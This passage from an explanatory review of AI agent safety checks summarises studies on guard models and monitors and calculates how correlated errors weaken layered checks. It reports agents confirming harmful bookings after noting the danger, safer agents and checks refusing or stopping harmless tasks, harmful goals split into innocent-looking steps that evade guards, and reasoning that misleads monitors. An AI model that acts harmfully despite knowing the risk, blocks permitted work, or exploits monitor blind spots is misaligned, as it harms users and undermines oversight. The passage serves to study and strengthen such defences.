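The agents had the relevant knowledge, since most of them rarely did harm once the user stated the danger. Reasoning helped them combine the facts but did not always change what they did. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with reasoning wrote down the conflict and then confirmed the booking anyway in at least 63% of its harmful runs. The two safest agents in the table also left more of the harmless tasks unfinished.

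Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied deliberate misuse in *AgentHazard*, using 2,653 tests that each divide a harmful goal into steps that look legitimate separately. Four guard models flagged fewer than 5% of the first steps. They flagged more when shown more steps, but even with the complete list, the best guard flagged only 27% of the tasks. A check on the whole plan therefore still has to recognise that the steps are harmful in combination.

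### What a second check adds

A second check is most useful when it has information the first one lacks. In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), monitors usually detected more malicious tasks when they saw an agent's reasoning as well as its actions. Copying an image, for instance, could be part of a backup or a theft, and the reasoning often showed which. In a few cases, though, the reasoning led the monitor to misclassify a harmful action as harmless.

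Suppose one check reads the plan, another reads the finished output, and each misses 10% of harmful cases. If their errors are independent, both miss $0.1\times0.1=1\%$. In general, the share that both miss is

$$m_1m_2+\rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two miss rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors. With both rates at 10%, this is $0.01+0.09\rho$. A correlation of 0.3 raises the combined miss rate from 1% to 3.7%, and a correlation of 1 raises it to 10%, so the second check adds nothing.

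Errors can be correlated even if the checks share no training data or code, because some cases are hard for both. Suppose 90% of harmful cases are easy and each check misses 2% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each check misses 82%. Each check still misses 10% overall:

$$0.9\times0.02+0.1\times0.82=0.10.$$

But even if the errors are independent within each group, both checks miss

$$0.9\times0.02^2+0.1\times0.82^2\approx0.068,$$

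or 6.8% of all cases, nearly seven times as many as the simple calculation suggests. An attacker who can keep trying makes this worse by concentrating on the hard cases, where 67% get past both checks.

A robot's planner and the model that checks its plan might share blind spots if the two models are similar. AgentHazard provides weak evidence for this, since three guard models from the same family had similar detection rates, but they could still have missed different cases.

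SEAM provides better evidence. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues showed models the pages from each task and asked whether to proceed or stop. With reasoning, the models failed to say "stop" for 3–10% of the harmful tasks. The rate was 11–19% for the tasks where the check was most needed, because the same model had carried out the harm when acting as the agent.

A check like this would still have caught most of the harm. If an agent carries out half of the harmful tasks and the check misses 19% of those, the system lets through 9.5% of the harmful tasks instead of 50%. If the check's errors were independent of the agent's and its miss rate were 10%, the system would let through 5%. The check would also interrupt harmless work, since the models output "stop" for 9–15% of the harmless versions.

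The check also needs to have the relevant information available when it runs. In another experiment, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues paused DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at the final page and asked whether it should go ahead, without reminding it of what it had read earlier. This reduced harmful confirmations by only 5.3 percentage points without reasoning and 11.5 with it. The model answered "stop" in 29–45% of harmful tasks when the fact about the person was on the booking site, but in only 2–14% when the agent had read it earlier in an email.

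Two checks can also work better than the simple calculation suggests if their errors are negatively correlated, which can happen when each check specialises in what the other misses. A trace filter is suited to leaks and an answer filter to escapes, so together they can cover both. But if the answer filter also reads the trace, harmless-looking reasoning may cause both filters to miss the same harm.
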